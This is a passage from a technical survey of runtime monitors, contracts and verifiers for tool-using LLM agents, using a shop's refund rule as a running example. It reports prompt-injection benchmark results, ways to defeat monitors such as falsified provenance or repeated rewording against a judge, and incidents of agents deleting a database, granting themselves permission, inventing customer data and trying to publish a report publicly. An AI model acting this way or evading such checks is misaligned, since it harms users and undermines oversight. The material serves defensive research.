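Agents with the procedures in their prompt completed 87% of permitted requests when there were few constraints, but only 18% when there were ten or more. ContrAgent's completion rate stayed at 77% or above. With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its verdicts do not depend on the agent's model.

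Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may follow long procedures better. Two of the three researchers also have ties to Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models and counted an attack as stopped if a contract would have blocked one of its calls. The attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others put the attacker's text into the agent's reply. This supports the objection that monitoring tool calls leaves an agent's text unprotected.

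Contracts like these require someone to write down the procedures in advance. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) instead derives conditions from each user's instruction. The paper cites a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database. The user had told the agent not to make destructive changes without permission, but nothing checked its commands against that instruction.

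Their system, RefineAct, first has a language model translate the instruction into logic and then into a plan. Each step of the plan has a precondition, which must be true before the step, and a postcondition, which the step makes true. During the run, a checker lists the postconditions achieved and blocks any step whose precondition is not on the list. In a refund task, "staff approved order 117" would be a postcondition of asking for approval and a precondition of paying. For R1, the checker would have to list this postcondition only if staff approve the request, not whenever the agent asks.

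RefineAct also searches for risky text, such as `DROP`, the command that deletes a database table. On 144 emulated tasks from ToolEmu, it cut the failure rate from 77% to 39% and raised the average quality of the work from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 0 to 3. Many failures remain because the checker is exact only about the conditions it receives. As in VeriGuard, a language model writes those conditions, and it can omit something the user cares about.

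### Monitors that predict violations

Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen is allowed, and the violation happens when the ten minutes run out, which the monitor can't block. A shield could look ahead to prevent the violation, but it would need a model of what the environment can do. A monitor could instead learn from past runs how often each situation leads to a violation, and step in when the risk becomes too high.

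Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Developers first choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the stove on?" and "Is the robot in the kitchen?", and the answers define the state. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from each state i to each state j:

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

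Here nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 to each count ensures that a possible move missing from the data still has a nonzero probability.

The chance h(i) of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state i satisfies

h(i) = Σⱼ P(j | i) · h(j)

where h is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any state from which a run can't reach one. ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe, 1 − h(i), falls below a threshold θ.

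The shop could use this method to predict which runs will reach the step limit before the customer gets an answer. Suppose its records show the following pattern, leaving out the added 1s for simplicity:

| Current state | Next: working | Next: retrying | Next: customer answered | Next: out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Retrying a failed call | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

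This gives two equations:

h(working) = 0.2 · h(working) + 0.1 · h(retrying)

h(retrying) = 0.5 · h(working) + 0.5

The solution is h(working) = 1/15, or about 7%, and h(retrying) = 8/15, or about 53%. With θ = 0.5, the monitor lets the agent continue while it is working and intervenes when it starts to retry a failed call. The harness could then pass the request to staff while there is still time.

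The example also shows how a Markov chain can give a misleading estimate. An agent that starts retrying at step 3 has 12 steps left, while one that starts at step 14 has only one. Both get the same 53% estimate because the state does not include the step number. The shop could add it, but each state would then appear less often in the records, making the estimates less reliable.

### How reliable the predictions are

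ProbGuard comes with a confidence bound for the estimated chance of staying safe. If p is the true chance and p̂ the estimate, then with enough data

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with at least 95% confidence. In slightly simplified form, it is enough for the past runs to have left each of the m states at least n times, where

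n = (1.1 · B)² · ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

B measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can add up in the final estimate. With four states and B = 1, each state needs about 307 visits. With B = 10, each needs a hundred times as many. In the household tasks that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues modelled, B ranged from 1 to 481. For driving, it was between 10 million and 100 million, because a car stays in the same state for a very long time. For driving, they therefore used a weaker guarantee that needs between 185 and 1,016 traces.

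Their experiments used only 30 traces per scenario, so the bound does not apply to the published results. The researchers say this openly, and argue that the monitor is useful with much less data than the guarantee requires. For a household agent based on GPT-4o mini, they report:

| Response to a warning | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
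| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the run prevented nearly all the unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Adding a warning to the prompt kept most of the completed tasks, but the agent could ignore the warning.

In simulated driving, where the driver was not a language model, the monitor raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios at θ = 0.3. Its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, so some were too late to be useful. At θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

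Even with enough data, the bound compares the estimate only with the process that produced the data. ProbGuard collects its traces before deployment and does not update them during use. If the shop switches to a new model, rewrites the prompt or starts receiving a new kind of request, the old probabilities may no longer apply, and the bound would not show this. A fraudster can also choose messages that lead the agent down a path that is rare in the traces.

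*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates its model after every step of the run to keep up with such changes. The model is a learned Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. For instance, a coding agent chooses to run its tests, and the tests then pass, fail or time out. A model checker uses the updated model to calculate quantities such as the highest probability of fixing the bug and the expected number of remaining steps. If that number is very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and the monitor can alert a person or end the run.

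The highest probability applies to an agent that always makes the best choice, so the real agent may do worse. Continual updating is also slow to reflect a sudden change, because most of the data still describe the old behaviour. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept, applies it to an agent that repairs software, and reports no measurements of whether it makes agents safer.

### Models that judge other models

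Checking a rule such as "The agent never promises a refund before staff approve it" requires interpreting what an email means. Another language model can read the email and judge whether it promises a refund, which can't be determined from a list of tool names and arguments.

Some coding agents already use a model to decide which commands may run without asking the user. In Wu and colleagues' tests of Caper, Claude Code's automatic approval blocked few harmless tasks but prevented little of the harm. The test tasks were especially hard for a judge because the dangerous ones differed from the harmless ones only in the tool's hidden behaviour.

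Other judges block too much. The second language model on SOPBench blocked so much that the agent completed only about a quarter of the permitted requests. Xiao and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a classifier trained to detect prompt injections cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to about 8%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 72.6% to 41.9%.

Some judges perform much better. LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, combines a detector for malicious prompts, a model that audits the agent's reasoning and a static check of generated code. Dantas and colleagues report that LlamaFirewall reduced the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%.

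Judges can also find problems that rules miss. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agents at work, ContrAgent's contracts caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. ContrAgent did better overall than GPT-4o as a judge, but a newer judge with access to a memory of earlier cases outperformed both. In the unsafe records that ContrAgent missed, the danger was in the meaning of the text.

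A judge is sound if it rejects every forbidden action, however an attacker words the request. Nobody can currently prove this about a large language model, so developers can only measure how often the judge fails on a sample of cases, and that rate applies to similar cases. If a judge misses 2% of fraudulent requests and its errors are independent, a fraudster who tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

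Real errors are not independent, but a determined fraudster also learns from each refusal. An approval check in ordinary code gives the same answer on the fiftieth attempt as on the first.

The judge may also share the agent's weaknesses, particularly if both use the same model and read the same misleading email. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model can produce an unsafe plan and then justify it when asked to criticise it.

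The shop can still add a judge without weakening R1 if the harness issues a refund only when both the rule engine and the judge allow it. A mistake by the judge may then delay a legitimate refund, but it cannot let through an unapproved one.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a system from medicine for judging how far to trust a body of evidence. It has four levels, from High to Very Low. A claim loses a level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, tests that differ from real use, and too little data. None of the nine claims reached High, two reached Moderate, and seven were Very Low. These four concern agents and their monitors most directly:

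| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | One study of 16 agents on 2,000 test cases | Moderate |
| Enforcement during the run achieves 100% compliance in closed domains | Agent-C and AgentSpec | Very Low |
| A probabilistic monitor can warn 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | ProbGuard | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves a model's plans by about 20% | One study | Very Low |

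A rating of Very Low means larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The ratings are fairly generous, because the reviewers started every claim at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

A single reviewer selected the review's 38 studies, and a repeat search found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed, including AgentGuard. Progent, ContrAgent and RefineAct are not among the 38 either, so the review does not rate the evidence for them.

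The ratings apply to measured results, not to the logic of enforcement. A correct rule engine that receives every refund request and accurate approval records will block every refund that R1 forbids, regardless of future benchmark results. But the shop cannot work out by logic alone how many customers its agent will still serve. GPT-5 completed 4.5 percentage points more tasks with Agent-C in simulated retail and airline work, but an agent with different tools and rules might gain nothing or do worse.

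## Writing the rules and recording the trace

A monitor can work as designed and still allow a refund that the shop meant to forbid. The formal rule, whether written by a person or a program, may differ slightly from the one the shop intended, or the trace may omit or misreport an event that the rule depends on. Proving that the monitor's code is correct doesn't reveal either mistake.

### One rule, two formulas

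In temporal logic, R1 looks like this:

G ∀o: refund(o) → ◆ approved(o)

As before, G means "always". ∀o means "for every order o", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Whenever the agent refunds an order, staff must already have approved a refund for that order. A translator could easily write this instead:

G ∀o: refund(o) → ◆ ∃p: approved(p)

Here ∃p means "for some order p", so one approval, for any order, permits refunds for all of them. Simple tests may not reveal the difference:

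| Trace | Intended rule | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve order 117, and the agent refunds order 117 | Complies | Complies |
| The agent refunds order 117 with no approval | Violation | Violation |
| Staff approve order 117, and the agent refunds order 118 | Violation | Complies |

A developer who tests with only one order will never notice the mistake. It is easy to make, because people often say "no refund without approval" and don't mention the order. The simplest temporal logics also have no variables such as o, so the most direct way to write R1 in them is the mistranslation.

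Two formulas are semantically equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them. Software can check this automatically for standard temporal logic, and *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses such a check to score translations. The check only works if there is already a correct formula to compare with. Benchmarks include one, but the shop doesn't have one, which is why it is asking for a translation.

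### How often language models mistranslate

Shop managers rarely know temporal logic, so a language model is an obvious choice for translating their rules into it. Much of the evidence on how well models translate comes from a related task, turning descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists objects, their starting state and a goal, and a program called a planner searches for steps that reach the goal.

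*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this task built from three simple domains, including block stacking. Different PDDL texts can describe the same problem, so to compare two texts, its checker turns each into a graph, adds the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tries to match the objects in one graph with those in the other. Of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Most of the incorrect translations were still solvable, so a planner would have returned a valid plan for the wrong problem.

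Dantas and colleagues cite this result when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, but newer models have since done better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested models on 60 problems from the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 described 93.2% of them correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 described 96.7% correctly at the first attempt and 100% after feedback from a parser, a planner and a second language model.

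Planning problems that involve time and quantities remain harder to assess. Between 7% and 25% of the two models' translations matched the reference version, although at least 93% passed every automatic check. Neither result shows how many translations are correct, because the strict comparison may reject correct ones and the automatic checks can miss errors. GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, also judged whether translations were faithful, but Rosa and colleagues agreed with only 13 of the 24 verdicts they examined.

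R1 concerns the order of events, which calls for temporal logic instead of PDDL. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and tested it on two such logics. Two other projects, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026), built tools specifically for translation into temporal logic. *LTLGuard* raised the share of valid formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to 93%, but most of them still had the wrong meaning:

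| Test | Translator | Valid formulas | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL, Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| PDDL, Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% |
| PDDL, Rosa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, after feedback | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal logic with time limits, Wang, Luo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | – | About 52% |
| Temporal logic without time limits, Wang, Luo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | – | 35–50% |
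| Temporal logic, *NeuroNL2LTL* | Its own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Temporal logic, *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with its tools | 92.8% | 38.5% |

GPT-5.2's scores probably understate its ability. The benchmark contains 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could match every formula. An older model trained specifically for this task got only about 2% wrong, which suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors came from unfamiliar conventions. The temporal-logic tests did not include the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better, as newer models did on PDDL.

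Some requirements cannot be translated into formulas. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) uses 90 goals from eight planning domains, four standard and four inspired by video games. Colleagues who had never used PDDL wrote most of them. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the concepts available. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the 90 correctly, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the inexpressible goals. If the shop asked for a rule that the agent treat customers fairly, a formula that limits the length of its emails would be worse than an error message, because staff might think the rule was in force.

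### Checking a translation without a correct answer

A translator can ask the user what an ambiguous request means. Dantas and colleagues describe two systems that do this, NL2Spec and ClarifySTL, but find that such dialogues reduce errors without eliminating them. For R1, a useful question would come from a trace that one candidate formula allows and another forbids. A manager who knows no formal logic could answer, for example, "Staff have approved a refund for order 117. May the agent now refund order 118?"

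Wang, Luo and colleagues instead automatically estimate whether a translation is reliable. One model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original request. The system also translates the request five times and checks how many formulas are equivalent. Agreement is only weak evidence that a translation is correct, since 37.5% of the consistent translations were still wrong.

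The system declines to give a formula if the combined score is too poor, and the researchers can limit how often it accepts a wrong one. With a limit of 10%, it accepted 34.7% of translations into the logic with time limits and none into the logic without them. The 10% is a share of all requests, including those the system declines, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong (10 divided by 34.7). That is too many for a rule about money, so the shop would still need someone to review each formula.

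Some systems have a language model choose the rules as well as write them. In LogicGuard, which Dantas and colleagues include in their review, one model studies complete runs of an agent and proposes temporal rules for it to follow. The agent became better at mining diamonds in Minecraft than two earlier systems were. But a better game score doesn't show that the rules include everything an owner would forbid. A shop has no equivalent score, and it may discover a missing rule only when the agent does something the rule would have prevented.

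### Replaying recorded attacks

A monitor needs an accurate record of events as well as a correct formula. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed runs that other researchers had recorded and published through MonPoly, an established monitor whose temporal logic can refer to individual objects and elapsed time. No agent ran during the study, so it measured when a monitor would have raised an alarm but not how an agent would have reacted.

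The main analysis used AgentDojo runs in which GPT-4o was the agent. Attackers targeted 6,680 of these runs and succeeded in 1,931, and another 123 were benign. The study also used STAC, a collection of 483 attack chains in which each call looks harmless until the last one does the damage. Five general rules required an earlier approval before the agent could:

- delete or cancel something
- switch off a protection
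- pay or transfer money
- send data outside
- operate a device or change its settings.

A program classified each call by keywords in the tool's name. For example, it counted `delete` as a destructive action and `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval. In one STAC chain, the agent searched a database, read a record, obtained confirmation and deleted the record. The program passed only the approval and the deletion to the monitor, which correctly raised no alarm.

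The rules detected 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but they also flagged 29.3% of the benign runs. With only 123 benign runs, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The results varied widely between AgentDojo's four settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks detected | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
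| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In the banking setting, attackers and most customers want the agent to move money, so the rules flagged nearly every attack and most of the legitimate work. In the travel setting, agents rarely made payments or sent data outside, so the rules flagged few attacks and little legitimate work.

The alarms also came at different times:

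| First alarm | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At the harmful call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

(The 71.8% for STAC counts only chains with an alarm at the final call. It leaves out seven in which only an earlier call triggered one.)

Early alarms on AgentDojo had a median lead of one tool call. An enforcing monitor could also have blocked the calls that triggered an alarm at the last moment. But an ordinary email that the agent sent before the attacker's transfer may have triggered an early alarm, so an early alarm does not mean that the monitor had detected an attack.

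DejaVu, which uses a different algorithm, and a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof both flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the false alarms did not come from a faulty monitor. The classification of tools was less reliable. The keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched the end of "Slack", so inviting someone to Slack or removing them from it counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Fixing this raised detection in the Slack setting from 40.3% to 63.9%.

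### Approvals that nobody could give

The five rules were meant to depend on history, but AgentDojo's traces contained no approvals. The monitor raises an alarm when

risky(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)

is true, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If no approval ever appears, the second part is always true and the formula reduces to risky(a). A simple list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. The 29.3% therefore says little about R1 in the shop, where the harness records approvals and the monitor would raise no alarm for an approved refund.

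Better record-keeping alone would not fix the benchmark. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve what the agent proposes. STAC has conversations, but a search of the users' messages found permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 chains.

They then examined τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which agents must ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a monitor would catch.

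None of the three attack collections in the study records when events happened, so a monitor cannot check them against a rule such as "no refund within 24 hours of a refusal". The researchers wrote their own logs to demonstrate timed rules. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly allowed an agent to export data 12 hours after consent but flagged the same action after 48 hours. These examples show that the logic can express timed rules, but they do not show that such rules would catch real attacks.

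### Recording where a value came from

Some AgentDojo traces did contain useful history. In the banking runs, the agent often looked up past transactions before making a payment. Replacing the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient is missing from earlier account data reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of benign runs, but also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 benign banking runs with GPT-4o, but runs with other models showed the same pattern. Across 700 benign runs, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

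A rule like this depends on provenance, the record of where a value came from. Attackers can falsify that record if a monitor wrongly treats their text as account data. When the researchers added false provenance to the runs that the rule had flagged, 94% of the banking alarms disappeared, as did 99% of the alarms from a similar rule about email recipients.

The defence is to trust a value only if it appears in the reply to a lookup that the agent made. The harness can check this because it carries out the lookup and receives the reply. Text that only resembles a reply has no matching request. With this change, none of the false provenance worked, and the detection rate and number of false alarms stayed the same. The defence would still fail against an attacker who controlled the tool behind the lookup.

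The careless and careful versions of the rule give the same verdicts on ordinary traces, so a developer has to test them with falsified data to find the difference. For the shop, the careful version takes a customer's address from the result of `lookup_order`, never from the body of an email.

A trace must also identify who performed each action. Kekatos and colleagues found in their simulated medical evacuations that an agent could grant itself permission to release a patient's record and then release it. They fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any that came from the agent.

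Names must also match across the system. One part of their system looked up permissions by partner organisation and another by the type of network the data would enter, so the monitor refused all 33 test runs in which the agent had permission to open a data feed. The shop would have the same problem if staff approved order "117" and the agent requested a refund for "#117".

Timing can also be wrong without causing a visible error. One tool call may change several facts at once, such as a record's location and its access rights. If the harness logs these changes as successive steps, a rule that counts steps will treat them as further apart than they were. Kekatos and colleagues therefore log all of a call's effects at the same moment.

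They also found three tools that could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without triggering the relevant check. For instance, an agent that could not forward a record could copy it there instead. They added a test that tries every tool that can move a record and requires a refusal each time. The shop could likewise attempt an unapproved refund through every tool that can send money.

### A trace format with twelve fields

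To make rules about history testable, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes recording twelve fields for each event. An entry for a refund might look like this:

```
timestamp:     2026-12-05 14:02:11
actor:         support agent
tool:          issue_refund
action:        payment
object:        order 117
recipient:     card used for order 117
source:        reply to lookup_order, call 3
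approval_id:   A-2041
session_id:    run 88213
state_before:  paid, goods returned
state_after:   refunded
trust_domain:  shop's order database
```

A monitor can use `object` and `approval_id` to look up the approval and check that it is for order 117, so an audit would catch the mistranslated R1. The `source` and `trust_domain` fields record where the recipient's details came from, and a monitor can use the two state fields to detect a second refund for the same order. An enforcing monitor has to decide before the tool runs, when the final state is still unknown, so the harness must fill in `state_after` afterwards.

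The harness has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. The harness should write every entry itself, because a model that filled in `approval_id` could invent a number. If the shop's software gives staff no chance to respond to a proposed refund, that field will stay empty.

### Rules about what a text means

Even a complete and accurate trace leaves some rules out of reach. A structural monitor, which checks the type, order and arguments of actions, can verify that the agent sent an email to the right customer after looking up the right order. It cannot check whether:

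- the email promises a refund that staff have not approved
- the email describes another customer's situation without giving a name
- the reply answers the customer's question, as R3 requires
- the explanation that the agent gives staff is accurate.

The replay study estimates that about 29% of STAC cases involve harm of this sort, such as abusive text. On R-Judge, where many of the unsafe records involve bad advice or leaked secrets, the study's five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. The study treats this as a limit on structural monitoring in general. That conclusion seems too strong, because ContrAgent's more specific contracts caught most of the unsafe records in R-Judge, though they also missed those whose danger lay in the meaning of the text.

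Labelling data in advance helps only partly. Kekatos and colleagues gave their structural monitors correct labels for every sensitive record, and a third of the test attacks still succeeded. In one, the agent wrote a supposedly anonymous summary that still identified the patient. The summary had no label because the labels were assigned before the agent wrote it.

When they added a check of the text itself, their strictest setting stopped all the attacks. But the check was only a list of suspicious words, which an attacker could avoid by rephrasing. Their system therefore marks its verdicts as presumptions, and the operator can choose whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to a person for review.

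The shop could treat possible promises the same way and hold those emails for staff. It could also let the agent choose from fixed messages and have the harness offer "Your refund is on its way" only after an approval. The rule about promises would then be as easy to enforce as R1, but a customer with an unusual question would have to wait for a person to answer.

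## What an agent does after an action is blocked

Suppose the shop's rules are correct, the trace is accurate, and the monitor blocks an unapproved refund for order 117. A conventional program would usually crash or follow an error-handling branch that a programmer wrote in advance, so a reviewer can read the code to see what happens next. In an agent, the harness adds the refusal to the trace and the model picks another action. It might ask staff for approval, request the same refund again, or promise the customer money by email.

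Agents rarely give up after an action is blocked. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without typical company security limits on network access, system files and administrator rights. Under the strictest limits, success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167%. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable, the share of runs that stopped early hardly changed (2.4% without limits and 2.7% with them), but the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of one agent and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code.

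Those workarounds were legitimate, but an agent's second choice can also be worse than its first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### Safe and unsafe success

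To measure what a monitor does to an agent's work, we need to count completed tasks and broken rules together. For each run i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it broke a rule and 0 if it didn't. Over n runs, the success rate (SR), safe success rate (SSR) and unsafe success rate (USR) are

SR = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ

SSR = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

USR = SR − SSR

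Suppose the support agent handles 100 refund requests without a monitor. It completes 70, but in 20 of those it pays without approval. Its success rate is 70%, made up of 50% safe and 20% unsafe success. The shop then adds a monitor for R1, which blocks those 20 payments. If the agent goes on to get approval in 12 of the 20 cases, and nothing else changes, it completes 62 requests, all safely. The overall success rate falls from 70% to 62%, but the safe success rate rises from 50% to 62%.

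### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used these measures on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups. In the first, the model called tools directly. The second added a planning step and a verifier that checked each action for general mistakes, and the third also gave the verifier the company's rules. Three runs of each task made 2,970 runs in total. This table compares the first set-up with the third:

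| Model and tasks | Success, without → with verifier | Safe success, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although the planning step accounted for part of the increase. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers are good at spotting violations but agents seldom recover from a block.

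The results don't show that blocking caused the failures. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and GLM-4-9B did somewhat better with one in the airline tasks. These models also failed most tasks whether or not anything was blocked. Among runs with a planner and a verifier, the success rate was 21.3% with no rejections or technical errors, 18.7% with only rejections, and 13.1% with only technical errors, such as badly formed tool calls.

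The reported recovery rates range from 21% to nearly zero, but they count any completed task as a recovery, even if the agent broke a rule. The near-zero rate, for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, is based on only three rejections on safety grounds.

The verifier also missed the most common violation, invented data, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The verifier's prompt required it to approve all such lookups. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the model's non-compliant proposals in retail, but this figure apparently leaves out most of those lookups. Their results section defines it per proposed action, although their introduction and conclusion apply it to episodes.

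Two further features of the design limit what the study can show. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, under a different prompt, and after three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. A monitor for R1 should never do this, but it had little effect on the study's success rates. It happened in only 28 runs, and when the researchers counted those runs as failures, only one more task failed.

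### Stronger models and stricter monitors

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, ran a similar experiment with stronger models. Their verifier was again the same model as the agent, but when it blocked a call it named the missing step or the next question to ask. They used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts:

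| Model | No verifier | Rule-based guard with fixed error messages | Verifier that names the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of the verifier's gains came from requests that the agent should refuse. On the 26 tasks that required a change to a booking, two of the models did as well as before and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, so the verifier did not reduce legitimate work. The rule-based guard blocked too many legitimate changes, and its fixed messages led agents to retry blindly.

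A rule-based guard can do much better with more helpful messages. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as shop assistants serving both honest and manipulative customers. It compared hand-written rules with a model verifier, both of which told the agent which requirement it had missed and suggested a permitted next step. Among runs with at least one blocked action, 91.7% ended in the correct state with the rules and 64.6% with the verifier.

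The verifier blocked nearly six times as many calls as the rules did, including legitimate ones. In 101 of the 1,242 runs with honest customers, it never approved a call that the agent was entitled to make, and 100 of those runs failed. The rules never made this mistake, but they could not take the conversation into account. In runs with manipulative customers, agents made a forbidden or unauthorised change 8.4% of the time with the rules, 6.6% with the verifier and 17.3% with no guard.

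The best evidence on a monitor that never lets a blocked call run comes from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). The monitor checks each call against rules written in Lean, and a machine-checked proof shows that its decisions match the formal meaning of those rules. In tests on τ²-bench with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, it blocked 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor, 68.9% when it blocked calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it gave a reason. The gap between 72.7% and 70.9% is small enough to be chance, but some losses were larger, such as a 7.9-point drop in success on retail tasks when the monitor gave reasons.

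Strict enforcement can raise the success rate, as it did with Agent-C. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a gain on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where a forbidden change makes the final database incorrect, so the task counts as failed. Blocking the change gives the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. On retail tasks, enforcement slightly lowered the success rate.

### Choosing a response

A harness can respond to a forbidden call by halting the run, refusing with a reason, substituting a permitted call, having the agent make a new plan, or handing the decision to a person. The best choice depends on what was wrong with the call. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have fixed them, which suggests a response for each group:

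| What the call needed | Refusals | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A different tool | 534 | Name the tools that the agent may use |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | Name the step and let the agent replan |
| Different arguments | 252 | Suggest or substitute permitted ones |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | Tell the agent so |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Ask the customer |
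| Nothing, because the rules forbid the action | 153 | Explain this, and hand over if the customer objects |

**Halting** is the simplest response, but it abandons tasks the agent could have finished. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) compares responses in 37 artificial cases where an agent can't tell whether a tool call worked. Stopping at once led to a safe, completed task in two cases, both of which had met their goal before the agent acted. Simple rules for checking and waiting succeeded in 28. Halting can also be unsafe, for example if the agent has unlocked a customer record and stops before locking it again.

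**Refusing with a reason** takes almost no extra work if the monitor already knows which rule the call would break. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents given no reason repeated the same call and were refused again 30% of the time. Giving a reason lowered this to 22% and raised the number of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48. Those 48 were still only 9% of blocked actions, partly because many of the others were unnecessary or forbidden outright.

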